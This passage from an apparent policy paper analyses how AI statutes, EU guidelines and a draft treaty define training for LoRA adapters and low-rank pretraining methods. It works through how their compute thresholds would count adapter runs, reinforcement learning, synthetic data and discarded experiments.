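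The same bill defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning, removing safeguards and combining the model with software. Because this definition refers to capabilities, it covers adapters whether or not they change the weights. The original developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications.

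*California SB 53*, enacted in 2025, doesn't define fine-tuning. To decide whether a model is large enough to regulate, it counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" by the developer. A developer who denied that adapter training was fine-tuning would still have to explain why it wasn't a material modification.

SB 53 defines a model weight as a trained number "in a frontier model". It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If a company keeps its latest post-training in a separate adapter, a thief could steal the adapter without the base model. Whether the requirement covers the adapter depends on whether its numbers are "in" the frontier model. They probably are if the company runs the two together, but the definition could be read either way.

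New York has largely followed California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the version of the law that the state adopted in 2025. A legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the governor signed the final text on March 27, 2026, that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that it aligns some key definitions with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version also follows California on which models it covers. Adapter training by a developer therefore probably counts the same way in both states.

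### The European guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines give "training compute" two meanings. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model, and providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

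The literal argument has some force only against the wording for ordinary models, where one could say that the parameters an adapter run updates are not "in the model". However, the Commission takes a broad view of what a model is, because techniques such as merging and quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits) make it hard to say where one model ends. It also treats fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model. If someone modifies a model with an adapter, the calculation most naturally covers the modified model, including the adapter. The wording for the most advanced models leaves little room for the argument, because training can contribute to capabilities wherever the new parameters are stored.

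### Five cases

Suppose a company trains an adapter and serves it beside the frozen base model for years without ever merging the two. Under the draft treaty this is a training run, and SB 53 and the European guidelines very probably count the computation. It is less clear whether SB 1047 does, because its definition of fine-tuning refers to adjusting the weights of an existing model. A definition that excludes unmerged adapters would miss the ordinary way to serve many customers from one base model.

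If an adapter is merged before release, the published file is a complete set of weights that differs from the original, and all of these texts should treat it as a fine-tuned model. When someone creates a model by combining weights, the European guidelines' rules for cumulative compute also count the computation used to train those weights. Under a strictly literal rule, though, the modification happens at the merge. That is too late for the draft treaty's procedure, which requires a state to report a large training run and inspectors to approve it before it starts.

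When an adapter is trained on a copy of a model quantised to four bits, the rounding changes almost every stored base weight but teaches the model nothing. The model learns only during the adapter run, which leaves those weights unchanged. An inspector who compared base weights would therefore detect the rounding but miss the training. SB 1047 would have covered this case reasonably well, because it counted fine-tuning a derivative as well as fine-tuning the original. Under the draft treaty, the adapter run is a training run, but simple rounding is not, because it involves no search or learning.

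An adapter published without its base model may be only a few dozen megabytes, and it can't answer questions by itself. It is not a general-purpose model under the AI Act, whose definition requires the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. It also would not have been a derivative under SB 1047, because every category of derivative was a copy of a covered model and the adapter file contains no copy. The person who downloads both files and runs them together creates the modified model. A definition of training is easier to apply, because the adapter was trained before it was published. Rules about training can therefore apply to the adapter's maker, while rules about releasing models may apply only to its users, or to nobody.

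A customer may send examples to a company that trains an adapter on its own machines and keeps both the adapter and the base model. The customer chose what the model would learn, but the company ran the optimizer. For such cases, the European Commission suggests in a footnote to its guidelines that control over the model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, which points to the company. Elsewhere, the guidelines say that an organisation is the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market, which points to the customer.

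SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", and it is similarly unclear whether this includes modifications a customer orders. The draft treaty is clearer about who must act, because it requires each state to prevent forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. The state where the chips are located can act without deciding whether the customer or the company did the training.

### Three ways to write the rule

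A drafter can avoid these doubts by defining training as any process that optimizes numerical parameters, existing or added, that help determine an AI system's outputs. This definition treats merged adapters, unmerged adapters, designs that can't be merged and soft prompts the same way, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing one over another. Developers can also easily tell whether it applies, since they know when they are running an optimizer.

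The drawback of this approach is its breadth. It counts a student who trains an adapter to imitate a cartoon style as performing a training run. It also counts a company that trains a filter to block harmful answers, because the filter's parameters affect what the user sees. The drafter therefore has to define what belongs to the AI system and, more importantly, exempt small runs. The draft treaty already exempts them by requiring no approval or oversight for runs below a certain size.

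Another choice is to **exempt adapters** by name. The best case for this is practical. Hospitals, universities and small firms use adapters because they are cheap, and inspectors could never check all of them. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general capabilities rather than greatly increasing them, and that many people therefore see no immediate need to monitor it. An exemption would also spare small users from working out how much computation they had used.

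A legal exemption for adapters would have to define them, and there is no natural technical definition. At a high enough rank, an adapter has as many parameters as the matrix it modifies. A cap on rank wouldn't help much, because a series of small merged adapters can add up to a high-rank change, and a cap on the number of parameters would miss reinforcement learning that needs very few. With an exemption, a company could move nearly all its post-training into adapters, and perhaps some pretraining too. In their notes on defining AI, Scher and colleagues warn that a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers towards methods outside the definition. An exemption for adapters would create the same incentive, but towards a method that already exists.

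As a narrower alternative, the draft treaty lets its technical body authorise exceptions for activities the body considers safe, such as medical technology, and withdraw them later. This protects the hospital without exempting everyone who uses the same mathematical method.

The remaining choice is to **exempt runs by size or effect**, whatever the method. A size limit is easy to explain and can be absolute or relative. SB 1047 used an absolute limit to decide who counted as a developer. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations, and that no agency could change that figure. The limit applied to each person's own spending, so several people could have tried to avoid it by splitting a large run. The overview relied on common-law standards to prevent that.

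A relative limit compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training run. The European Commission uses a third of the original compute as its indicative test for when a modifier becomes a provider, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning above 15%. To apply such a limit, the person doing the fine-tuning needs to know how much compute was used to train the base model. An earlier draft of SB 1047 required developers to supply enough information for this. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi paraphrased the requirement as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four". The European guidelines provide substitute figures for modifiers who can't determine or estimate the original compute. Either kind of limit can miss an important adapter, because a short run that uses little compute can remove a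 model's safeguards.

An exemption based on effect would address that directly. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the compute figure is only an indication of such a change. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers must explain how they decide what is substantial. An early version of SB 1047 went further and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

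A test based on a training run's effects is closest to what regulators care about, and it doesn't depend on how the trainer produced the change. But nobody can measure a run's effects before it happens, so this test can't be the only condition for permission to start. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also takes expertise that most people who train adapters don't have. If they assess their own work, many will conclude in good faith that the change was minor.

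These choices are partly compatible, because a rule can define training broadly and then exempt runs below a stated size. That seems better than exempting adapters, which would exempt large adapter runs too, whatever the size threshold. Including adapters in the definition places very little burden on small users if a size limit then exempts them. Tests of effect fit better at release, when there is a finished model to examine. The drafter would also need a clause that adds together related runs on the same base model, or a developer could divide one large run into many small adapters that each fall below the limit.

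## Training whole models through low-rank updates

Researchers already split large training runs into many small low-rank updates so they can pretrain language models on chips with too little memory for ordinary training. A rule that exempted low-rank training to spare hospitals and hobbyists could therefore exempt pretraining as well. How much that matters depends on how good the resulting models are.

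### ReLoRA: one adapter after another

Pretraining has to turn random weights into useful ones, and the limited rank of a single LoRA adapter rules out so large a change. Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, use a series of adapters instead. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way for the first part of the run.
2. Freeze the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts, and attach an adapter of rank 128 to each.
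3. Train the adapters for a few thousand steps. (The embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the small normalisation layers keep training in full.)
4. Merge the adapters into the frozen matrices.
5. Give each adapter fresh starting values, erase 99% of the optimizer's running averages, and drop the learning rate to zero before raising it again over 50 to 100 steps.
6. Go back to step 3.

The optimizer reset is necessary because Adam's running averages record the directions of recent updates. Without the reset, these averages would push the new adapter in the same directions as the old one, and the merged change would gain little rank. Resetting them made training diverge unless the learning rate also restarted from zero.

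Lialin and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on 1.2 to 23.1 billion tokens of web text. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 17 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Their largest model reached 17.27, compared with 16.83 for ordinary training. Training with a single LoRA adapter, added after an initial period of ordinary training and never restarted, gave 18.23.

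ReLoRA's results depended heavily on ordinary training, though. The best run at 1.3 billion weights used ordinary training for its first third. In a model of 130 million weights, perplexity was 27.03 when the ordinary start ended and 25.04 after ReLoRA, compared with 29.77 for ReLoRA without the ordinary start. Under a rule that counts only direct changes to existing weights, the first third of the largest run would be training, and the rest would be adapter work whose results were occasionally added to the weights.

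ReLoRA mostly saves memory. At the same batch size, the 1.3-billion-weight run needed 22.3 GB per chip instead of 27.8 GB. The run took 86 hours instead of 93.5 on eight A100 chips, partly because the spare memory allowed larger batches. By a rough estimate, freezing the matrices for two-thirds of the run cuts its total arithmetic by about 15%.

### How the ranks add up

The rank of a sum of matrices can be as high as the sum of their ranks, but no higher. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the sum has rank 2.

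Now suppose a ReLoRA run trains and merges 32 adapters of rank 128 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Leaving out the scaling constant, the total change is

$$B_1A_1 + \dots + B_{32}A_{32} = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 & \cdots & B_{32} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_{32} \end{bmatrix}$$

Because 32 × 128 = 4,096, both matrices on the right are 4,096 by 4,096, and the product of two such matrices can be any matrix of that size. So in principle, 32 rounds can make any change to the matrix that ordinary training could.

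A later adapter may overlap with an earlier one or partly undo it. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) states that a sum of two matrices has at least the rank of the larger one, but this isn't true in general, since a matrix plus its negative is zero. The original runs also stopped well short of 32 rounds. The model with 350 million weights went through three, so its low-rank phase could add a change of rank at most 384, out of a possible 1,024. Even so, Lialin and colleagues found that the change looked more like the result of ordinary training than that of a single adapter. Merging much more often, about every 100 steps, should have raised the rank further, but gave worse perplexity.

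### GaLore: compressing the gradient

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, save memory without attaching any adapter. Their method computes the full gradient $G$ of each weight matrix $W$ as usual. Every 200 steps or so, it also breaks $G$ into directions by singular value decomposition and keeps the $r$ strongest as the columns of a matrix $P$. Each training step then projects the gradient onto those directions, runs Adam on the smaller result, and expands the update to full size. With $\eta$ as the learning rate, and again without a scaling constant:

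$$R = P^{\top}G, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, P\,\mathrm{Adam}(R)$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r$ = 1,024, $R$ has a quarter as many numbers as $G$, so Adam's two running averages take up a quarter of the usual memory. Each update has rank at most $r$, but $P$ changes during the run, so the sum of the updates can have a higher rank, as in ReLoRA.

GaLore changes the model's own weight matrices at every step, which satisfies even the narrowest weight-update definition. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) likewise classifies GaLore as an optimizer and LoRA as an adaptation method. GaLore uses no adapters, so an exemption for adapters wouldn't cover it, but one for "low-rank training" might well do so, even when GaLore is used to pretrain an entire model.

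Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on web text, all starting from random weights. They left out ReLoRA's ordinary start to make the comparison fair. These are the perplexities:

| Method | 60M weights | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| GaLore | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
| ReLoRA without an ordinary start | 37.04 | 29.37 | 29.08 | 18.33 |
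| LoRA on a frozen random base | 34.99 | 33.92 | 25.58 | 19.21 |
| Two thin matrices and no base | 78.18 | 45.51 | 37.41 | 142.53 |
| Training tokens | 1.1B | 2.2B | 6.4B | 13.1B |

GaLore came close to ordinary training at every size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. On a model with 7 billion weights trained on 19.7 billion tokens, it scored 14.65 against 14.61 for ordinary training, though Zhao and colleagues ran that comparison only once and didn't tune it. *Fira* (2024) objects that GaLore loses the part of the gradient outside the chosen directions and that this hurts performance, but any harm in these runs was small.

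GaLore still computes the full gradient, and its decomposition adds work, so it doesn't save any arithmetic. In a test with 1 billion weights, it added 17% overhead compared with a version of Adam that stores its averages in 8 bits. It saves enough memory to train a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, but training on one card would be very slow. Zhao and colleagues used 64 A100s for their run on 19.7 billion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of six operations per weight per token. A single A100 would need more than four weeks at its full rated speed.

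### LoRA-the-Explorer: many adapters at once

*Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents LoRA-the-Explorer, a method that trains the adapters in parallel. Every worker machine holds the same frozen weights and trains its own adapter on its own share of the data, typically for ten steps. The system then averages the products of the adapters' matrices, merges the average into the shared weights and starts the next round. Workers can keep the frozen weights in 4-bit form, and Huh and colleagues estimate that each worker would then need about a third of the usual memory.

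Huh and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. With 32 adapters of rank 64, a small model classified 73.7% of test images correctly on a 100-category task, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training. At rank 16, accuracy fell to 60.4%. They found that the method works well when the number of adapters times their rank exceeds the largest dimension of the model's matrices. At rank 64, that product was 2,048 and the largest dimension was 1,536. Together, the low-rank adapters can make a full-rank change.

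On a harder task with 1,000 categories, the same model, with about 22 million weights, needed 40% more training data to match the 68% accuracy of ordinary training. The method therefore uses more computation but less memory and less communication between machines. Huh and colleagues also report good results for small language models trained on Shakespeare and on simple stories, but say the method still needs testing on larger models.

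In their experiments, as in the table, merging and restarting a single adapter without an ordinary start doesn't catch up with ordinary training. It did beat never merging in their tests, which is true at only two of the four sizes in the table. They suggest that it fell short because the gradient's rank rose during training, so one low-rank adapter could follow less and less of it. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the gradient's rank falls under certain assumptions. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might, because GaLore keeps choosing new directions.

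### Later methods and the largest run

The largest published run of this kind appears to be one at Meta. In *GaLore 2*, Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens, using 256 H100 chips and a rank of 1,024. Its loss on unseen text was slightly higher than that of a model trained the ordinary way for the first 150 billion tokens, lower for much of the middle of the run, and about the same at the end. The two models also had similar average scores on standard tests, but these scores are weaker evidence than the loss because on some tests both models were close to guessing (0.51 on a sentiment test with two possible answers).

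By the same rule of thumb, this run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is real pretraining, but only about 3% of the computation needed to train a model of 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The run also depended on a faster approximate decomposition, because the original version could take 20 minutes each time it computed new directions for a model of this size.

*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) removes the full-sized matrices altogether. It builds every weight matrix outside the embeddings as a product of two thin matrices and trains only those. Training this way can fail badly, as the last method in the table shows. Doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so nothing keeps the two in proportion, and updates to the product can become large enough to make training fail. Janson and colleagues fix this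 with an optimizer called Spectron, which limits the size of each update.

A model of 454 million weights trained with Spectron matched an ordinary model of 780 million trained with the same amount of computation. The smaller model takes less computation to run, but not less to train. The thin matrices are the only weights in those layers, so a weight-update definition clearly covers this method. An exemption for low-rank training would exempt the whole training run.

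*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes a similar method, LORO, that matched ordinary pretraining for a model with 1 billion weights. *ELAS* (2026) speeds up models built from thin matrices by setting half of the numbers passed between layers to zero. Its tests also used models with up to 1 billion weights.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-rank methods, including ReLoRA and GaLore, with ordinary training in models of up to 350 million weights. The trained models differed internally even when their perplexities were close, though GaLore's were the most similar to the ordinarily trained ones. Perplexity alone may therefore miss differences in what the models can do.

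### A frozen random base

Suppose a developer fills a large model's matrices with random numbers, freezes them, and trains adapters on trillions of tokens without ever merging the adapters into the base. At the end, the base weights are still random, and nearly everything the system has learned is in the adapters.

A definition of training that covers any optimized parameter, existing or added, sensibly counts the adapter run as training. The literal reading, under which training means changing the weights of an existing model, is least plausible here because it implies that no training took place, even though the run produced a working language model.

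The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the same answer. A randomly initialized base model performs no tasks, so the developer is not modifying an existing AI, and the treaty's higher limit for pretraining would rightly apply. California's SB 53 counts the original training run, which in this case is the adapter run.

Exempting adapters by name would exempt all of this training, however large. A limit relative to the base model's training compute, such as one third, would cover every adapter run, however small, because the random base used no training compute. Publishing only the adapter files would also amount to publishing the model, because anyone with the software and the seed, the short number that started the random number generator, could regenerate the base.

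The method is possible in theory. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves that, under mild conditions on rank and architecture, adapters can make a frozen network exactly match another one. The proof doesn't show that training will find those adapters.

The experiments are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by training one LoRA adapter on each frozen random matrix. Their model with 1 billion weights reached a perplexity of 19.21, slightly worse than an ordinary model with about a third of the weights and half the training tokens. The adapters had rank 512 and up to half as many numbers as the matrices they modified, so their arithmetic cancelled most or all of the savings from freezing the base. Results were much worse at lower rank. With rank-128 adapters, Lialin and colleagues' model with 350 million weights reached a perplexity of 57.11, compared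 with 18.66 for ordinary training.

Huh and colleagues report that using many adapters per matrix matched ordinary training across a range of tasks, at least in small models. They mostly used a version that merged the adapters after every step, which is mathematically equivalent to never merging them. But 32 adapters of rank 64 contain roughly seven to eleven times as many numbers as the matrix they modify, so a developer who kept them all unmerged to avoid a rule would need more memory and computation.

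The frozen random base is therefore a good test of a definition's wording, but developers are unlikely to use it to evade one. A loosely worded exemption for low-rank methods is the more practical danger, because GaLore performs almost as well as ordinary pretraining and a developer would give up little by adopting it.

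## Counting the compute of an adapter run

A LoRA run usually trains less than 1% of a model's parameters, yet it takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Estimating its FLOP from the size of the adapter can easily give a figure a hundred times too low. The right figure is easy to work out for a simple run, but contentious when the run involves sampled answers, generated data or failed attempts, which the European Commission and the AI treaty count differently.

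### Why LoRA costs two-thirds as much

Thinking Machines Lab derives the ratio from a single square weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. It counts multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. For each token, full fine-tuning computes the layer's output $Wx$, the error signal $W^{\top}\delta$ and the weight gradient $\delta x^{\top}$, and each takes $N^2$ multiply-adds.

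LoRA drops the weight gradient but keeps the other two products, since adapters in the lower layers can't get their gradients unless the error signal first passes through the frozen matrices above them. It also adds the adapter's own arithmetic. $A$ and $B$ hold $NR$ numbers each, where $R$ is the rank, and each matrix needs the same three products, which adds $6NR$. The ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning is therefore

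$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

With $N$ = 4,096 and $R$ = 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiply-adds and full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million, a ratio of 0.67. At rank 256 the ratio is 0.79. The two methods take equal compute at a rank of $N/6$, here about 683, and LoRA takes more at higher ranks.

Full fine-tuning of a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ training tokens takes about $6PD$ FLOP, and LoRA takes about $4PD$. LoRA also needs six operations per token for each adapter parameter, but these are negligible at low rank. $P$ counts the base model's parameters, not the adapter's. $D$ counts a token each time the model trains on it, so three passes through 10 million tokens make 30 million. The European Commission counts tokens the same way in the annex to its guidelines, where 164 passes through 61 billion tokens give a $D$ of about 10 trillion.

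The $4PD$ rule applies when every layer has an adapter. If the trainer puts adapters only in the upper half of the network, the backward pass can stop at the lowest adapter, and the compute falls to about $3PD$.

It also assumes fairly short texts. The attention part of each block compares tokens with one another, which takes more work as the text gets longer. Thinking Machines Lab leaves this work out and warns that it could be significant for long texts. For a model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, the comparisons add roughly 8% to the arithmetic of full fine-tuning on texts of 4,000 tokens and double it at about 50,000. Freezing the weights doesn't reduce this extra work, so at 50,000 tokens LoRA would take about 83% as much compute as full fine-tuning.

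The Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, which restricts $6PD$ to models whose parameter count is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Every modern language model meets this condition. The Commission probably meant to compare the length of the text with the length of the token vector, as the usual derivation does.

### Two worked runs

Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with rank-16 adapters on all layers. The run takes about

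$$4 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) = 9.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Real training reaches only part of that speed, and at 40% of peak the run takes about 40 minutes. Full fine-tuning on the same data would take 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour at the same speed, but at 12 bytes per weight it would need 96 GB of memory, and the chip has 80 GB.

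With a 70-billion-parameter model, the LoRA run takes 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six hours at the same rate. The 16-bit weights alone take up 140 GB, so the trainer would have to store them in 4-bit form, as QLoRA does, or spread them over several chips, neither of which changes the FLOP count much.

An outsider who doesn't know the model or the data can estimate the compute from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The last factor is usually a guess. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which for the 40-minute run would give 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a quarter too high. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its public figures on training runs, prefers counting operations when enough is known about the model and data.

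### Counting only the adapter

The rank-16 adapter in the first example has about 44 million parameters. Using that number in the $6PD$ formula instead of the base model's 8 billion gives 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about 120 times too low.

The error from this method grows as the adapter shrinks. A rank-1 adapter on the same model would appear to need 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, although the chip does almost exactly the same amount of computation. For the 13-parameter adapter that improved a 7-billion-weight model's performance in mathematics, the method gives 2.3 billion operations for 30 million tokens, which a phone could do in less than a second. No regulator should accept such a figure, but one definition in the European guidelines could be read to allow it.

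The Commission's definition for models outside the systemic-risk category counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Even if an adapter run qualifies as training, a company could argue that only the operations on the adapter contribute directly, because only the adapter changes. On this view, the passes through the frozen weights are necessary for the update but not part of it, like the electricity supply.

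The compute used in the frozen layers is hard to treat as overhead, like electricity, because LoRA's gradients depend on those layers' results. The gradient for $A$ depends on the layer's input $x$ and the error signal $\delta$. All the frozen layers below contribute to $x$. Computing $\delta$ requires a complete forward pass to get the loss, then a backward pass through all the frozen layers above. Changing a frozen matrix would therefore change the update, while changing the electricity supply would not.

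The narrow reading also conflicts with how the Commission counts ordinary training. In full fine-tuning, $Wx$ and $W^{\top}\delta$ account for four of the six operations per weight. If these products contributed only indirectly, the formula for ordinary training would be $2PD$, but the Commission uses $6PD$. Its more general formula multiplies the number of passes by all the operations in a full pass, forward and backward. An adapter run computes the same two products for the same purpose, so the Commission should count them there too.

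*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in deployed models". It calls this approach inclusive by default and would require clear criteria for any exclusion. That fits the broad reading, which counts all computation in the passes that compute the gradient, much better than a narrower one. The word "directly" can still exclude something under the broad reading, as a company might argue it must, because generating training data, scoring answers and testing the model happen outside those passes.

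Counting is harder when the adapters are only in the upper layers. The frozen lower layers then produce the same output for a given example every time, so the trainer can compute these outputs once, save them and train on the saved copies for many passes. It is sensible to count the lower layers' compute because it feeds directly into every update, even though it looks more like preparing data than training. It should be counted only once, since the chips performed it only once.

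### Work around the update

Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute for data generation and reinforcement learning, which current rules often don't count. These activities can account for most of the compute in an adapter run.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it is trained on. Each token takes about $2P$ operations to generate and, with LoRA, another $4P$ to train on. Sampling therefore accounts for a third of the operations, compared with a quarter in full fine-tuning. Its share rises when some answers aren't used for training. Common methods reward each answer relative to the average of its group, so a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides almost no training signal. If the trainer uses only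 a tenth of the sampled tokens, sampling accounts for five-sixths of the operations.

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) describes a small run of this kind, which improved a 1.5-billion-weight model's reasoning for about $9. Two chips took turns sampling and training. The best version came after 450 steps of 32 answers each. Each answer had at most 3,584 tokens, for a total of at most 52 million. The method also compares the model with its original version, which takes another forward pass. Excluding the short prompts, the run needed at most about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

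Training that version cost $8, which bought about eight chip-hours, so each chip averaged at most about 20 trillion useful operations per second, a small part of its peak speed. In such runs the model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. A hardware estimate that assumes 40% or 50% utilisation can therefore be several times too high. Wang and colleagues estimated their FLOP from run times and hardware, so their totals may also be too high.

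The Commission's cumulative total for models with systemic risk includes the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Answers sampled during reinforcement learning fit this rule well, but they fit the definition for ordinary models less well because the model generates each answer before the pass that computes the gradient.

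The draft treaty's definition of a training run, in Article II, includes reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires sampling, so the compute used for sampling probably counts under the treaty.

If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the 30 million tokens in the first worked example in advance, the writing took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than four times as much as the adapter run. If it wrote ten drafts for every one the trainer kept, the figure is 4.2 × 10¹⁹. The Commission includes this compute in the cumulative total, but the provider may leave it out if the data is publicly accessible, because nobody could reliably tell such data from other public text. A provider could therefore remove most of the run's compute from its total by publishing the dataset, which seems a poor result.

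The treaty's definition of a training run probably doesn't cover generating data in advance, because using a finished model to write text doesn't optimize anything. The same forward passes would then count if they took place inside a reinforcement learning loop, but not beforehand.

Both rulebooks give little detail about models that judge the answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The compute used to run a reward model isn't on its list of exclusions and would count under its general rule, since the scores help to improve the model being trained.

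### Repeated and abandoned work

The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so trainers often discard most of them and compute them again when needed. This can add almost a full forward pass, which raises the operations a LoRA run performs from about $4PD$ to about $6PD$. In the first worked example, the time would rise from 40 minutes to an hour.

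The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out. That makes sense, because two trainers who produce identical adapters should report the same total even if one had less memory. *Article II* instead bases FLOP on "the number of mathematical operations done", which would include recomputed operations. This wording is easier to check against chip records. But because the two rules differ, an inspector has to know about recomputation before comparing chip records with a European provider's declaration.

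Counting failed runs makes a larger difference. Wang and colleagues put the cost of every experiment and test in their paper at $798, nearly 90 times the $9 for the best model. Epoch AI makes the same point about large developers, which spend heavily on experiments and unreleased models before the final run begins.

The Commission doesn't require a provider to count work that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it. If a trainer tries ten learning rates and keeps the best adapter, the other nine runs seem to fall under this exclusion. By contrast, the treaty's definition expressly includes large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters (hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate or the rank). It is arguable whether ten small runs are "large-scale", but ten runs near a legal limit surely would be.

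Testing is a less obvious part of the same problem. Wang and colleagues saved 17 versions of the best model during one run and tested them all. The tests cost about $17, slightly more than the training, and the version they chose came from about halfway through the run. The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic" work such as evaluations, but Wang and colleagues used these tests to choose which version to release, which improved the result. There is a stronger case for excluding the updates made after that version, because they contributed nothing to the released model.

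### Precision and mixture-of-experts models

Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they are usually faster with shorter numbers. The Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its precision. *Article II* uses the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number, whichever is higher. The draft doesn't specify the conversion, but it rates chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits, and the same weighting would count a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit operations. An 8-bit operation would count as half, but the raw count is higher, so it still counts as one.

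The two rules therefore differ only for formats longer than 16 bits, which developers seldom use for the large matrix products in language models. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count under either rule. QLoRA doesn't change the count either, because it stores the frozen weights in 4 bits but multiplies them in 16. Precision matters more when estimating compute from hardware. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on the wrong peak speed could be off by a factor of two.

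In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward parts, called experts, so $P$ in the $6PD$ and $4PD$ formulas should be the number of parameters each token uses. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. A LoRA run on 30 million tokens takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting all 30 billion parameters would overstate this tenfold. The Commission recommends $6PD$ only for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. For other models, its general formula of passes times operations per pass gives the right answer, as does counting the operations performed.

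| Item | European Commission, cumulative total | *Article II* of the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled in reinforcement learning | Counted, including discarded ones | Probably counted |
| Synthetic data written in advance | Counted unless publicly accessible | Probably not counted |
| Recomputed activations | May be left out | Counted, on a literal reading |
| Discarded runs | May be left out if they only taught people lessons | Counted in large-scale searches |
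| 8-bit operation | One | One |
| 32-bit operation | One | Probably two |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Operations in each pass | Operations done |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported figure | None stated |

The Commission's 30% margin covers most good-faith uncertainty about the compute of a simple run. It doesn't quite cover the error when a provider applies the standard $6PD$ formula to a LoRA run at rank 16, because the true figure is about 32% below the reported one. At rank 256 on an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter adds enough computation to reduce the error to about 25%, which is within the margin.

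The choice of rulebook can change the count far more. Suppose a trainer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and LoRA, samples 30 million tokens, trains on all of them and recomputes the activations. The trainer does this at ten learning rates and keeps one adapter. Under the Commission's cumulative rules, the count is $6PD$, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under *Article II*, if the search qualifies as large-scale, it is ten times $8PD$, or 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 13 times as much.

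## How compute thresholds treat modified models

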